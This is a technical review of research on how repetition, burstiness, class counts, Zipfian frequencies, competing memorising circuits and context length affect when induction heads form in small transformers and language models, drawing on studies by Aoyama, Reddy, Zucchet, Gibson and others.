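| Has occurred before | | | | | | | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Has the same successor as before | | | | | | | yes | no | yes | no |

Four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of these four have the same successor as before, since B follows A again and F follows E again. The second B is followed by E instead of C, and the last F has no successor, so the reliability is 0.5.

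Frequency and reliability also describe burstiness. A sequence with no repeats, such as A B C D E F G H, has a frequency of zero. The bursty sequence A B C D A B E F, in which A is an image and B its label, has a frequency of 0.25 and a reliability of 0.5. Aoyama and colleagues give its frequency as 1/8, but that is the share of repeated pairs. Making image-label data burstier raises both frequency and reliability, so the experiments with Omniglot could not separate their effects.

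### More repeats in natural text

Adding or removing repeats in real text would break its grammar, so Aoyama and colleagues selected passages instead. They used CC-100, a corpus of web text, to build training sets in which 30% to 100% of passages contained at least one repeated pair of adjacent tokens. They chose 64-token passages because almost all passages of 1,024 tokens contain a repeated pair.

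In the 30% setting, no induction heads formed within a billion tokens. In the other seven settings, the share of repetitive passages had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the slope after the onset (p = 0.002) and of −0.64 with the onset itself (p = 0.12). Heads tended to start forming earlier when there was more repetition, but this trend was not statistically significant.

This result does not rule out a moderate effect on the onset. With seven runs, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level. The onset was also measured coarsely. In ordinary runs with 64-token contexts and a batch size of 16, it came at about 21 million tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues saved a checkpoint only every 10 million tokens in that range.

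A large effect looks unlikely, which is a little surprising. If only passages with a repeated pair helped to build the circuit, then under plain gradient descent the minimal models would take 2.5 times as long to leave the plateau when 40% of passages have a repeated pair as when all of them do. A difference that large would probably have put the seven onsets in a clear order.

Reddy's model suggests one possible reason for the smaller effect. In that model, the first parameter to grow can do so as long as the right answer appears somewhere in the context. Passages without a repeated pair still repeat single tokens, so they can support this early stage. Repeated pairs matter more once the model has begun to match tokens and attend to the tokens that follow them, but by then the head is already growing. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A test could select passages for repeated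 single tokens while holding the number of repeated pairs constant.

### A grid of artificial corpora

Selecting passages changes frequency and reliability together, so Aoyama and colleagues also generated text in which they could set each one separately. They sampled 64-token sequences from the bigram statistics of CC-100, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The first 32 tokens of each sequence were all different. In the second 32, the program chose at each step whether to reuse an earlier token and, after a repeated token, whether to follow it with the same token as before. The researchers trained 60 two-layer models, one for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. This experiment tests whether induction heads form within a billion tokens, not when they start to form.

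The grid divides fairly cleanly into a region with induction heads and one without. With a reliability of 0.1, heads never formed, even at a frequency of 0.9. With a frequency of 0.1, they formed at every reliability from 0.3 upwards. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to the best prefix-matching score in each model, with frequency $f$ and reliability $q$:

$$\text{score}\approx\sigma\big(4.299\,(0.472\ln f+1.251\ln q+2.322)\big)$$

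Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The fit is good but not exact, with a typical error of about 0.14. Setting the score to 0.5 gives the boundary:

$$q = 0.156\,f^{-0.378}$$

The boundary is at a reliability of 0.37 when the frequency is 0.1, and at 0.20 when the frequency is 0.5. If the reliability is halved, the frequency has to rise more than sixfold to compensate.

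A simple calculation suggests why reliability matters so much. Suppose a model without copying assigns a probability of 0.01 to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. If the true probability is 0.1, learning this reduces the loss by at most 0.14 nats per repeated token. If it is 0.5, the maximum reduction is 1.6 nats. Raising reliability fivefold therefore increases the possible reduction about elevenfold, whereas making repeated tokens five times as frequent increases the total only fivefold.

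Aoyama and colleagues support the same conclusion by comparing mirrored settings. They say that a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 gives as many repeated pairs as the reverse, yet only the first produces heads. But by the sampling procedure that they print, the two settings do not give equal numbers of repeated pairs. Whenever the program continues a pair as before, the token it adds is itself a repeat. The actual frequency in the second half of a sequence then settles near

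$$\frac{f}{1-q(1-f)}$$

which is about 0.5 for the first setting and 0.9 for its mirror image. Repeated pairs make up almost half of the tokens in the first case and only about 9% in the second.

The conclusion also holds when the settings compared have about the same share of repeated pairs. A nominal frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.5 gives an actual frequency of about 0.18, so about 9% of pairs are repeated, as they are at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1. Induction heads form at the first setting but not at the second. The exponent in the fitted boundary is less certain, because the frequencies used to fit it differed slightly from those in the data.

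Repetition was not always enough to produce induction heads. When Aoyama and colleagues sampled from a distribution in which the next token did not depend on the current one, no head scored well on prefix matching, even with both settings at 0.9, although other measures showed some copying. Near the boundary, the overall distribution of token frequencies and the presence of word categories also mattered.

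### The boundary and real text

Aoyama and colleagues also measured frequency and reliability in the web corpora CC-100 and FineWeb and the mixed collections Dolma and The Pile. They don't compare these values with the boundary, so the last column here is calculated from their formula to allow the comparison. The other figures are averages for 64-token passages with the GPT-2 tokenizer.

| Corpus | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability needed at this frequency |
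|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 0.173 | 0.071 | 0.30 |
| Dolma | 0.216 | 0.144 | 0.28 |
| FineWeb | 0.212 | 0.157 | 0.28 |
| The Pile | 0.343 | 0.352 | 0.23 |

Only The Pile falls on the side of the boundary where induction heads should form. CC-100 has less than a quarter of the required reliability, and the formula predicts a prefix-matching score of almost zero. Yet Aoyama and colleagues trained models on CC-100 with this context length and tokenizer, and induction heads formed in all three random seeds. The boundary therefore fails as a test of whether real text will produce induction heads.

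The grid's settings applied only to the second half of each sequence, but accounting for this barely narrows the gap. We can estimate from the averages for 32 and 64 tokens that the second half of a CC-100 passage has a frequency of about 0.24 and a reliability of about 0.08. The reliability needed at that frequency is still 0.27, or about 0.30 after correcting the grid's frequencies as above.

Uneven repetition is a more promising explanation. In the generated text, every token was equally likely to recur and equally reliable as a predictor of the next token. Aoyama and colleagues say it is an open question whether this is a sensible way to imitate language. In real text, commas and words like "the" recur constantly with different successors, whereas a name split into two tokens may recur as a unit every time. An induction head can respond strongly to some tokens and weakly to others, so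 the unreliable ones need not impair it.

Suppose that a tenth of the repeats have a reliability of 0.7 and the rest have almost none. The average reliability would still be below 0.1, but the reliable tokens by themselves, with a frequency of 0.024, would be just inside the fitted boundary. They would fall outside it if we used the corrected frequencies, so unevenness between tokens may be only part of the answer.

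Reliability also varies widely across CC-100 passages, with a standard deviation of 0.094, which is larger than the mean. Many passages must contain almost nothing to copy, while a few are highly repetitive. The artificial text also lacks most of the structure of language, and the first half of each sequence contains no repeats, which is odd for training data.

Aoyama and colleagues separately guess at thresholds for natural text. Induction heads were absent or very weak with 32-token contexts, so they place the threshold for frequency between 0.1 and 0.2 and the one for reliability between 0.1 and 0.15. Their table supports the first range but not the second. Average reliability in CC-100 rises only from 0.049 at 32 tokens to 0.071 at 64, so if there is a threshold, it is below 0.1. Longer contexts contain more repeats of both kinds, but they also change other training conditions.

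Repeated patterns are twice as frequent in The Pile as in CC-100, and five times as reliable. Document length does not seem to explain the ranking of the corpora, since Dolma has the longest documents on average. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that subject matter explains it, because the mixed collections contain more than web pages. An independent count also suggests that repetition is common in The Pile. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that ignores the loss wherever a model could find the correct token by copying the continuation of an earlier pair. With the training setup of the Pythia models, this excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

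The tokenizer also affects reliability. On CC-100, reliability at 64 tokens is 0.057 with the LLaMA-3 tokenizer (a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens), 0.071 with GPT-2's (about 50,000) and 0.095 with T5's (about 32,000). A smaller vocabulary splits more words into pieces, and the pieces of a word recur together.

The Pile breaks this pattern, since its values are highest with the GPT-2 tokenizer. Even in four-token sequences, 8% of tokens are repeats with GPT-2's tokenizer, compared with 0.8% with LLaMA-3's. Indentation in code is a likely cause, because GPT-2's tokenizer encodes a run of spaces largely as separate, identical tokens. If so, some of The Pile's repetition in the table above is blank space. Aoyama and colleagues did not train models on each combination of corpus and tokenizer, so their table cannot show how much these differences affect when induction heads form.

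The frequency and reliability of repetition also don't account for whether the model has another way to predict the repeated token. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a dedicated copying component to models with 1.7 billion parameters. On a repeated random sequence, these models had only 4 heads with an induction score above 0.3, while ordinary models had between 13 and 15, yet the models with the extra component copied better. Repetition in the data seems to produce induction heads only to the extent that no other part of the model already uses it for prediction. The comparison covers only finished models, so it doesn't show whether the heads that did form appeared later than in ordinary models.

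### Repeats within and across sequences

An item can recur within one sequence or across many. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo et al., 2025) finds that both kinds of repetition shorten the plateau, for different reasons.

Their minimal model receives $T$ random vectors, each with $d$ components, and must output a fixed linear function of one of them. It has to learn both the function and which position to attend to. If the relevant vector appears $k$ times in the sequence, untrained attention gives it a total weight of $k/T$ instead of $1/T$. Let $w$ measure how much of the function the model has learned, and $a$ the lead of the relevant positions in attention score. Near the start of training,

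$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\lambda(1+a) \qquad \frac{da}{dt}=\lambda w \qquad \lambda=\frac{k}{\sqrt{d}\,T}$$

Both begin at zero, and the solution is $w=\sinh\lambda t$ and $a=\cosh\lambda t-1$. The output grows first and attention follows, as in the minimal models of induction heads. The time until the loss has fallen by a fraction $\varepsilon$ is approximately

$$t_\varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{2\lambda}\ln\frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda}$$

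Repeating the relevant vector $k$ times raises $\lambda$ in proportion to $k$, so doubling the repeats should roughly halve the plateau. Simulations of the minimal model closely match this prediction. In two-layer transformers trained with Adam, the plateau shrank as $k^{-0.8}$, so doubling the repeats shortened it by about 43%.

For repetition across sequences, Zucchet and colleagues made the relevant vector one particular vector with probability $p$ and random otherwise. The model soon learns the correct output for the common vector. This makes it worth attending to the relevant position, and better attention then speeds up learning for all the other vectors. According to the theory, the plateau becomes shorter by a factor of

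$$\sqrt{p^2 d+(1-p)^2}$$

With 64 components, this is 1.2 when $p$ is 0.1 and 4.0 when $p$ is 0.5. The advantage is temporary because the model trains on fewer examples of everything else and learns the remaining details more slowly.

To test these ideas on induction heads, Zucchet and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to recall associations. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens and ends with the first token of one pair, and the model must predict the second. The pairings change from sequence to sequence. The researchers added repetition within a sequence by including the queried pair several times, and across sequences by querying two tokens more often than the others. In tests on data without repetition, the ability could emerge four times sooner when training included repetition within sequences, and twice as soon when it included repetition across sequences.

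Zucchet and colleagues think this explains the effect of burstiness. They suggest that repeats within a sequence help the induction head form early, which favours in-context learning over memorising. Their fourfold speed-up is compatible with the small effect on onset that Aoyama and colleagues found in natural text, because the two studies measured and varied different things. Zucchet and colleagues date emergence by when accuracy first reaches 5%, so faster growth after the onset also counts as earlier emergence. They also added copies of the specific pair the model needed, whereas Aoyama and colleagues changed how many passages contained any repeated pair.

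Too much repetition can teach the model the wrong rule. If the queried pair usually appears more than once, the model can succeed by naming the most frequent partner in the sequence, without finding the query. Zucchet and colleagues found that models learned faster on the training data but failed on test sequences where each pair appeared once. With heavy repetition, test accuracy sometimes began to rise only late in training, probably because the training data still contained a few sequences without repeats.

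Repeating whole documents in the training data can weaken induction heads. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports that when models overfit to repeated data, their induction heads and their ability to copy text deteriorated disproportionately. In one two-layer model, a head that had memorised fixed combinations of tokens appeared to replace the induction head. A model that has memorised a document can predict its text without copying from earlier in it, so repeating documents can remove the benefit of learning to copy. Copying still helps a model predict names and phrases that recur within new documents.

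### The training samples that help most

Frequency and reliability summarise a corpus in two numbers. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* instead ranks individual training samples by how much they promote a particular head. Its estimate of the influence of a sample $z$ is

$$I(z)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$$

where $f$ measures how much the head raises the logits of the correct tokens on repeated random sequences, $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the loss on the sample, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. The gradients cover only the head's own weights. A positive score means that learning from the sample should also strengthen the head.

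The study traced induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. In the smallest, it scored all 1,024,000 samples from updates 1,000 to 1,999, and the top tenth accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of these samples were text other than ordinary prose, such as program code, LaTeX, database rows, XML settings files with long blocks of encoded data, and meaningless strings that repeat the same few characters. For the larger OLMo-2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the top samples looked more like repeated templates, such as lists of similar search queries, tables of months and values, and fragments of web-page code.

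A score of this kind is only an estimate, so the researchers tested it by retraining the Pythia models on altered data. Ignoring the high-scoring samples delayed or weakened the induction heads during the period studied, while adding second copies made them form faster. Ignoring or adding the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength in all conditions, so the samples mainly affected how fast they formed. The same method also worked for previous-token heads.

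Repeated pairs explain only part of the influence. In one control, the researchers inserted samples that contained the same repeated two- and three-token sequences as the high-scoring samples and matched them in domain and entropy. These helped less than the high-scoring samples did. It is unclear what else the high-scoring samples have in common. They may share regular spacing or long exact repeats, which neither frequency nor reliability would capture.

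The researchers also had a language model describe the patterns in the top samples and write programs to generate similar text. At the end of the measured period, models trained with some of this text had induction scores 10% to 16% higher than models trained without it. The higher scores could reflect an earlier onset or faster growth. The artificial text worked better than the real high-scoring text with up to 50,000 inserted samples but worse with 100,000, perhaps because it reused a limited set of patterns.

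The influential samples were spread evenly over training partly because the corpus is shuffled, so XML, code and other repetitive text appear at a nearly constant rate. Positive influence also outweighed negative influence in every stretch of the period studied. The data therefore steadily encouraged induction heads to form, and they formed abruptly because of the learning process itself.

As printed, the algorithm scores all samples with a single set of weights, so a sample's score depends on its content and not on when it appeared in training. Shuffled data should therefore produce an even spread, even if a sample's contribution depends on when the model sees it. The minimal models suggest that a repetitive passage changes the attention weights very little at the start of the plateau and much more near its end. Testing this would require scoring each sample at several points in training.

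## Number of classes, Zipfian frequencies and competing solutions

Copying is rarely the only way to predict a repeated token. A model that has memorised that "Angeles" usually follows "Los" gains little from finding an earlier "Los Angeles" in the same text. The value of an induction head therefore depends on how much the model can already predict from its weights, which depends on how many different items the data contain and how often each occurs.

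A rough calculation shows why the number of classes matters in item-label tasks. Suppose $K$ classes are equally common, each keeps the same label throughout training, and the context always contains the answer. A memorised label helps on one sequence in $K$, while a copying circuit helps on all of them. With 64 classes and a batch of 128 sequences, each class is the target about twice per update. With 1,024 classes, each is the target only about once every eight updates, but all 128 sequences still contribute to the copying circuit. More classes should therefore slow memorising much more than copying. If memorising finishes first, the loss is near zero and almost no gradient is left to build an induction head.

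Some studies of this competition measure when induction heads start to form, but many report only which solution the model uses at the end of training, and a few follow heads that form and later disappear. The same change in the data can favour induction heads by one measure and work against them by another.

### More classes and more varied items

The Omniglot experiments of Chan and colleagues mainly concern which strategy the network ends up using. When they raised the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, with 90% of the training sequences bursty, in-context learning improved and in-weights learning got worse. Having fewer examples of each class does not fully explain the decline, because the network with 1,600 classes memorised labels much more slowly even at the same number of exposures per class.

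Chan and colleagues rotated and mirrored the images to reach 12,800 classes. In-context learning increased again, but the transformations also meant that identical images could have different labels, because some characters look the same after a rotation or reflection. In a separate experiment, giving each class several possible labels also increased in-context learning. The label stayed the same within a sequence but could change between sequences, so memory could only narrow the answer to a few labels, while the context showed which one was correct.

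More variation within a class also led to more in-context learning and less in-weights learning. In the simplest version, every example of a character was the same image. Other versions added random noise to the pixels, and the hardest used drawings by 20 different people. The result surprised Chan and colleagues, because the variation made the task harder. Variation probably favours copying because copying only requires finding the best match among the eight images in the context, whereas memorising requires the network to tell apart every class in the training set.

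Reddy found the same pattern without images and with two attention layers instead of a 12-layer transformer. Each item was a noisy copy of its class vector $\mu_k$:

$$x=\frac{\mu_k+\varepsilon\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise, and $\varepsilon$ sets its strength. Two items of the same class have a similarity of about 0.99 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and about 0.5 at $\varepsilon=1$. More classes and more noise both increased in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. In Chan and colleagues' experiments on class count, every class had its own label, so classes and labels increased together. Reddy's classes shared 32 labels, so Reddy's results show that the number of classes matters even when the number of labels is fixed.

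The two studies differ on what happens when some training sequences lack the answer. Chan and colleagues found in-context learning even though 10% of their sequences were not bursty. In Reddy's task, the network always ended up memorising if any sequences lacked the answer, because copying alone could no longer bring the loss to zero. Training time may explain part of the difference, since Chan and colleagues stopped after 500,000 updates, when some of their networks were already moving from copying to memorising.

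A network can also learn both solutions when it needs both. Reddy trained a network on a mix of sequences with new classes and random labels, and sequences of familiar classes in which the answer could be missing from the context. Neither solution could handle all of these sequences alone, and the network learned both, even though all the familiar classes were equally common. The network therefore has enough capacity for both solutions, and the usual trade-off arises when either one is enough to remove the loss.

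### The effect of a Zipfian distribution

In ordinary text, a few words are very common and most are rare. To imitate this, Chan and colleagues made the probability of a class proportional to $1/\text{rank}^{\alpha}$, with 12,800 classes. The exponent $\alpha$ controls the skew. These shares follow from the formula:

| Exponent | Three commonest classes | Ten commonest classes | All other classes |
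|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.08% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 18% | 29% | 71% |
| 2 | 83% | 94% | 6% |
| 3 | 97% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

At a Zipf exponent of 0, the networks copied from the context and memorised nothing. At an exponent of 1, they did well both at copying labels for new classes and at recalling labels for the ten most common classes. At higher exponents, they lost in-context learning. At an exponent of 3, they also became worse at recalling the ten most common classes, because three of them made up almost all of the training data. The networks did not memorise the rarer classes at any exponent.

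Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1. Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and warn that the best exponent may differ under other training conditions. The networks were also less reliable at this exponent than the main result suggests, because the standard test compared only the two labels in the context. When Chan and colleagues let the networks choose among all labels, the networks often chose one that was not in the context, so accuracy was lower, though still above chance.

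Reddy's network also learned both solutions at an exponent of 1, again memorising only the most common classes. Reddy suggests that the two solutions develop independently, at different rates, until almost no loss remains. The network memorises common classes early because it sees them often. The many rare classes still produce enough loss for the network to form an induction head. Once the head works, the loss is close to zero for every class and memorising stops. With a larger exponent, the rare classes contribute too little loss for the head to form. With a smaller exponent, the outcome depends on whether there are enough classes to make memorising slower than copying.

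Both studies compare accuracy late in training, so neither shows how the exponent changes the onset. A higher exponent could delay the onset, because memorising common items removes part of the loss that would otherwise help to build the head. It could also bring the onset forward, since Zucchet and colleagues found that repeating some items across sequences can shorten the plateau.

### When memorising cannot help

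Singh and colleagues measured the effect of class and label counts on onset time in their task with random labels, where memorising cannot help. Starting from 50 classes and five labels, they increased each number separately, and both changes delayed the drop in loss. They then used clamping to supply the rest of the circuit and watched one part learn on its own:

| Change | Matching, learned alone | Copying, learned alone | Full circuit |
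|---|---|---|---|
| More classes | Slower | About the same | Later |
| More labels | About the same | Much slower | Later |

Singh and colleagues suggest that more classes require more precise matching and more labels require more precise copying. When they supplied only the first layer and let matching and copying develop together, adding either classes or labels slowed learning, and they could no longer distinguish the two causes.

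More classes therefore delay induction heads in this task but favour in-context learning in Chan and colleagues' experiments. The results are compatible because only Chan and colleagues' networks could solve the task by memorising. Extra classes can slow copying a little and memorising a lot, so the induction head may form later than it would with fewer classes but still before the network memorises.

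The result for labels is harder to reconcile with Reddy's minimal model. With two pairs in the list, the model's initial slope rises from 0.12 for five labels to 0.19 for 50, which should make the output part learn slightly faster. But the model uses a single number for the output weights of all labels. In a real network, each label has its own output weights and is the correct answer in only one in $L$ sequences, so each set of weights learns more slowly as $L$ grows. This would explain why copying took longer.

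In a language model, the same tokens serve as items and as labels, so a larger vocabulary means more of both. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads by making copying harder. Their experiments do not test this in language models, where changing the tokenizer also changes how often tokens recur.

### Nine artificial languages

To find out which properties of language matter besides repetition, Aoyama and colleagues built artificial languages with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. Each language is a table that gives the probability of every possible next token after each token. The researchers varied three properties:

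- **Token frequencies** follow a uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian distribution.
- **Local dependency** means that the current token affects which token comes next.
- **Categories** are groups of tokens with similar successors, as nouns or verbs have in English. The target for the similarity between two tokens' successor probabilities was 0.4 within a category and 0.1 between categories. In languages without categories, it was 0.1 throughout.

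These properties give twelve combinations, but three are impossible because, without local dependency, all tokens have the same successor probabilities and there can be no separate categories. For each of the remaining nine languages, Aoyama and colleagues trained models on text with three combinations of repetition frequency and reliability. As with the grid of artificial corpora, they checked only whether induction heads formed within a billion tokens.

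| Language | Frequency 0.1, reliability 0.1 | Frequency 0.1, reliability 0.3 | Frequency 0.9, reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipfian, with dependency and categories | No heads | Heads | Heads |
| Zipfian, with dependency only | No heads | No heads | Heads |
| Uniform or Gaussian, with dependency (four languages) | No heads | No heads | Heads |
| Without dependency (three languages) | No heads | No heads | Measures disagree |

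The middle setting is close to the boundary from the earlier grid, where the fitted formula predicts a score of about 0.24. Only the Zipfian language with categories produced heads there, by all four measures. This is consistent with the grid, where heads formed at the same setting with real word-pair statistics, which have both properties.

The Gaussian language with categories is a fair comparison because it closely matches the Zipfian one in predictability and in similarity within and between categories. The uniform languages match less well. Their between-category similarity was about 0.001 with categories and 0.01 without, far below the target of 0.1. The uniform language meant to have no categories also had weak ones, since the similarity within its groups was 0.09, more than eight times the similarity between them.

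The paper gives only one score for each language and setting, and near the boundary a different random seed might change the outcome. The safest reading is that Zipfian frequencies and categories can help when repetition is barely sufficient but make little difference when it is very weak or very strong.

For the languages without local dependency, the conclusion depends on the measure. At the highest repetition setting, no head scored well on prefix matching, and the paper's main text concludes that local dependency appears necessary for induction heads to form in this setup. But logit attribution, accuracy and mean rank were high for some of the same models, and the appendix concludes that they do form.

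Part of the confusion comes from how Aoyama and colleagues generated the text. The underlying language had no dependency between tokens, but the program then forced earlier pairs to recur. Within a sequence, a repeated token therefore predicted its successor, and a model could gain a great deal by copying. This explains why the models learned to copy, but not why the prefix-matching score didn't detect the copying. The models may have used a head that attends one position later than an ordinary induction head, where an earlier layer has stored a copy of the correct token. Such a head would raise the correct token's logit but score close to zero on prefix matching.

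### A simpler way to use the context

On some tasks, a model can make fairly good predictions without memorising or forming an induction head. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studies one such task, in which there is nothing to memorise. Each training sequence comes from a new random Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Most of the chains have two or three states, and the models are transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs.

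The best strategy is to count what has followed the current state so far. If state $i$ has had $N_i$ successors in the sequence and $c_{ij}$ of them were state $j$, the estimated probability that $j$ comes next is

$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

for $k$ states. Take the sequence A B A C A B A, with three possible states. The earlier As had the successors B, C and B, so the estimates are 1/2 for B, 1/3 for C and 1/6 for A. A head can compute this by attending to every token that came after an earlier A. Edelman and colleagues call it a statistical induction head, because it combines all the earlier cases instead of copying from one.

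A cruder strategy counts single tokens, or unigrams, and ignores their order. In the example, it favours A, the most common token, even though A has never followed A.

The models started with uniform predictions, then learned the unigram strategy, and later switched abruptly to counting pairs. To test whether the unigram strategy delays this switch, Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that single-token counts were no longer useful. The models then reached the same pair-counting solution sooner, even when tested on the original kind of data.

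An induction head improves surprisingly little on the unigram strategy. We can calculate the average loss for two-state chains with random switching probabilities and a very long context. For comparison, the second column covers chains that are equally likely to switch from either state, so both states are equally common and single-token counts don't help predict the next token.

| Strategy | Loss with ordinary random chains | Loss with equally common states |
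|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Counting single tokens | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Counting pairs | 0.48 | 0.50 |

With ordinary chains, counting single tokens already achieves about 60% of the possible improvement, so the induction head can add only 0.08 nats, compared with 0.19 when single-token counts are useless. The faster learning in the second case might therefore come from the larger gain from counting pairs, as well as from the absence of a distracting simpler solution.

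In Reddy's task, by contrast, the crude strategy of naming any label in the list helped the head form, probably because it trained the output weights, which the head also needs. A model of two- or three-state chains has very few outputs to learn, so it gains less from this early training. The simplified model that Edelman and colleagues analysed applies the attention weights directly to the input tokens and has no output weights to learn. A simple solution may therefore speed up the head's formation when it trains a component that the head can use, and delay it when it only lowers the loss.

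The analysis also predicts an intermediate stage, which Edelman and colleagues then observed in real transformers. While the first layer is learning to attend to the previous token, it also favours tokens three, five or any other odd number of steps back, although only the previous token is clearly useful. In two-state chains, the correlation between tokens $d$ steps apart is $\lambda^d$, where $\lambda$ is 1 minus the sum of the two switching probabilities. By a rough argument, the signal for looking $d$ steps back should be proportional to the average of $\lambda^{d+1}$. Since $\lambda$ is negative as often as it is positive, this average is zero for even $d$ and positive for odd $d$.

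### A race between memorising and copying

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, changed the Markov-chain task so that memorising became possible. They drew a fixed set of $K$ chains before training and took every training sequence from one of them, so $K$ measures the diversity of the data. Each chain has ten states, and the transformer has two layers, each with attention and an MLP.

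The network can now succeed by recognising which chain produced a sequence and recalling its transition probabilities. Recognition needs a shorter context than estimating the probabilities from scratch, but it fails on new chains. Together with the choice between single-token and pair counts, this gives four strategies:

| | Uses single-token counts | Uses pair counts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts from the context alone | Early in training, for almost any $K$ | Induction head |
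| Recognises a memorised chain | First stage of memorising | Later stage of memorising |

Park, Lubana and colleagues had described these four strategies in 2024. Gibson and colleagues reproduced them and identified the circuit behind each one. Which circuits appear depends on $K$:

| Number of chains | What happens to the induction head |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | It never forms, because the network memorises first |
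| About 94 to 7,000 | It forms, but with enough training the network switches to memorising |
| Above about 7,000 | It forms and should remain indefinitely |

In this task, the diversity of the data determines whether the head forms, but above the lower threshold, the time at which it forms does not depend on $K$. Singh and colleagues found that more classes delay the head, but their extra classes were new images to match. Here, extra chains use the same ten states, so matching does not become harder.

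The lower threshold is very sharp. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains, with different random seeds. Some formed an induction head fairly early, and the others had still not formed one after 50,000 updates. Their explanation treats the network's prediction as a mixture of two circuits, $a$ and $b$:

$$\hat\pi=\vartheta\,\hat\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b \qquad \frac{d\vartheta}{dt}\propto\hat\pi_a-\hat\pi_b$$

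Here $\hat\pi_a$ and $\hat\pi_b$ are the probabilities that the two circuits assign to the correct next state, and $\vartheta$ is the weight on circuit $a$. The circuit that predicts better gains weight. The gradient that trains circuit $a$ is proportional to $\vartheta$, and the gradient that trains $b$ is proportional to $1-\vartheta$, so the leading circuit learns faster and the other learns more slowly. If the weight adjusts quickly, a small early lead can decide the outcome, even when the losing circuit would have been better in the end.

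Two interventions support this explanation. In the first, Gibson and colleagues slowed only the learning of previous-token attention by shrinking its gradient. The lower threshold roughly doubled, so the network needed about twice as many chains to form an induction head. In the second, they made memorising easier by giving the network's second MLP the identity of the chain that generated each sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The first intervention is especially informative because it does not change what the network can represent, so it should not have moved a threshold that depended only on capacity.

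Nguyen and Reddy had already argued for a race of this kind in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning* (2024), while other work attributed such thresholds to limited capacity. Gibson and colleagues conclude that the race sets the lower threshold in $K$ and that capacity probably sets the upper one.

### Induction heads that later disappear

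Between the two thresholds, the induction head wins the race but does not give the lowest possible training loss. Recognising the chain predicts better, especially early in a sequence, when there are few earlier examples to count. The network therefore continues to memorise slowly after the head has formed, and eventually stops using the head. Gibson and colleagues measured how long this takes and found that the time grows approximately as

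$$\Delta\tau\sim(7000-K)^{-2}$$

According to this formula, the head lasts about four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and about 36 times as long with 6,000. The upper threshold is an extrapolation, because no experiment can run long enough to show that a head never disappears. A separate estimate of the threshold, based on the share of chains the network memorises, is about 5,000.

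Memorising 7,000 chains would mean storing 630,000 probabilities, since each chain has 90 that can vary independently. Gibson and colleagues built a minimal model of the memorising circuit to see which part runs out of capacity first. The first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the model averages these vectors over the sequence. The second MLP makes a prediction from this average and the current state. Adding a layer to the first MLP hardly changed the threshold, but removing one from the second reduced it about tenfold. The threshold also rose steeply with the length of the averaged vector. The difficulty seems to lie more in retrieving the right probabilities than in recognising the chain.

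These thresholds may help explain why in-context learning disappears in only some studies. Reddy's networks kept it, but in an earlier study by Singh and colleagues (2023), it faded in a 12-layer transformer trained on a finite dataset. Reddy suggested that larger networks may slowly memorise their training data. In Gibson and colleagues' terms, the upper threshold could be higher for a larger network, so the same dataset would fall below it.

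The values 94 and 7,000 come from ten-state chains and one small network, so they do not apply directly to language models. The comparison still suggests that pretraining on mostly new text is on the diverse side, because a model cannot recall a document it has never seen. This fits the stable in-context learning scores that Olsson and colleagues found after the transition. Repeating the same documents many times reduces diversity, which fits the damage that repeated data did to induction heads.

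### Parts that both solutions use

The competing circuits partly overlap. In Gibson and colleagues' networks, the induction head and the later memorising circuit both depend on previous-token attention in the first layer. In the second layer, the induction head attends only to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state, while the memorising circuit averages over the whole sequence. When a network switches from copying to memorising, the previous-token attention remains and only the second layer's attention pattern changes.

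The two solutions could therefore help each other at one stage and compete at another. If an induction head forms first, the previous-token head is already in place, which might make the later memorising circuit easier to build. At the lower threshold, the induction head competes with a different memorising circuit, the first to appear. That circuit uses only single-token counts and doesn't need previous-token attention, so slowing that attention down put only the induction head at a disadvantage.

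The averaging circuit can also learn to predict new chains. In the minimal model, this happened when the training data were diverse enough and the averaged vector had at least about 100 components, one for each transition probability between ten states. The second MLP could then read the probabilities directly from the average. Gibson and colleagues also trained full transformers in which they forced the second attention layer to average evenly, which rules out an induction head. Those with roughly 100 dimensions still learned to predict new chains. Good performance on new chains therefore doesn't prove that an induction head has formed.

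## Context length

Longer training sequences make induction heads start to form after fewer updates in language models, but later in most toy tasks. When Aoyama and colleagues raised the context length of language models from 64 to 2,048 tokens, the heads started to form after about a seventh as many updates. Under the bound that Muşat and colleagues proved for item-label pairs, the same 32-fold increase should make the heads take about 1,000 times as long to form.

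Measured in tokens, longer contexts delay induction heads in both toy tasks and language models. Measured in updates, they delay the heads in toy tasks but make them form earlier in language models. Those language models still need more tokens because each update contains more of them. The trends in updates differ because a longer context adds little besides distractors in a toy task, while in real text it also changes several other things.

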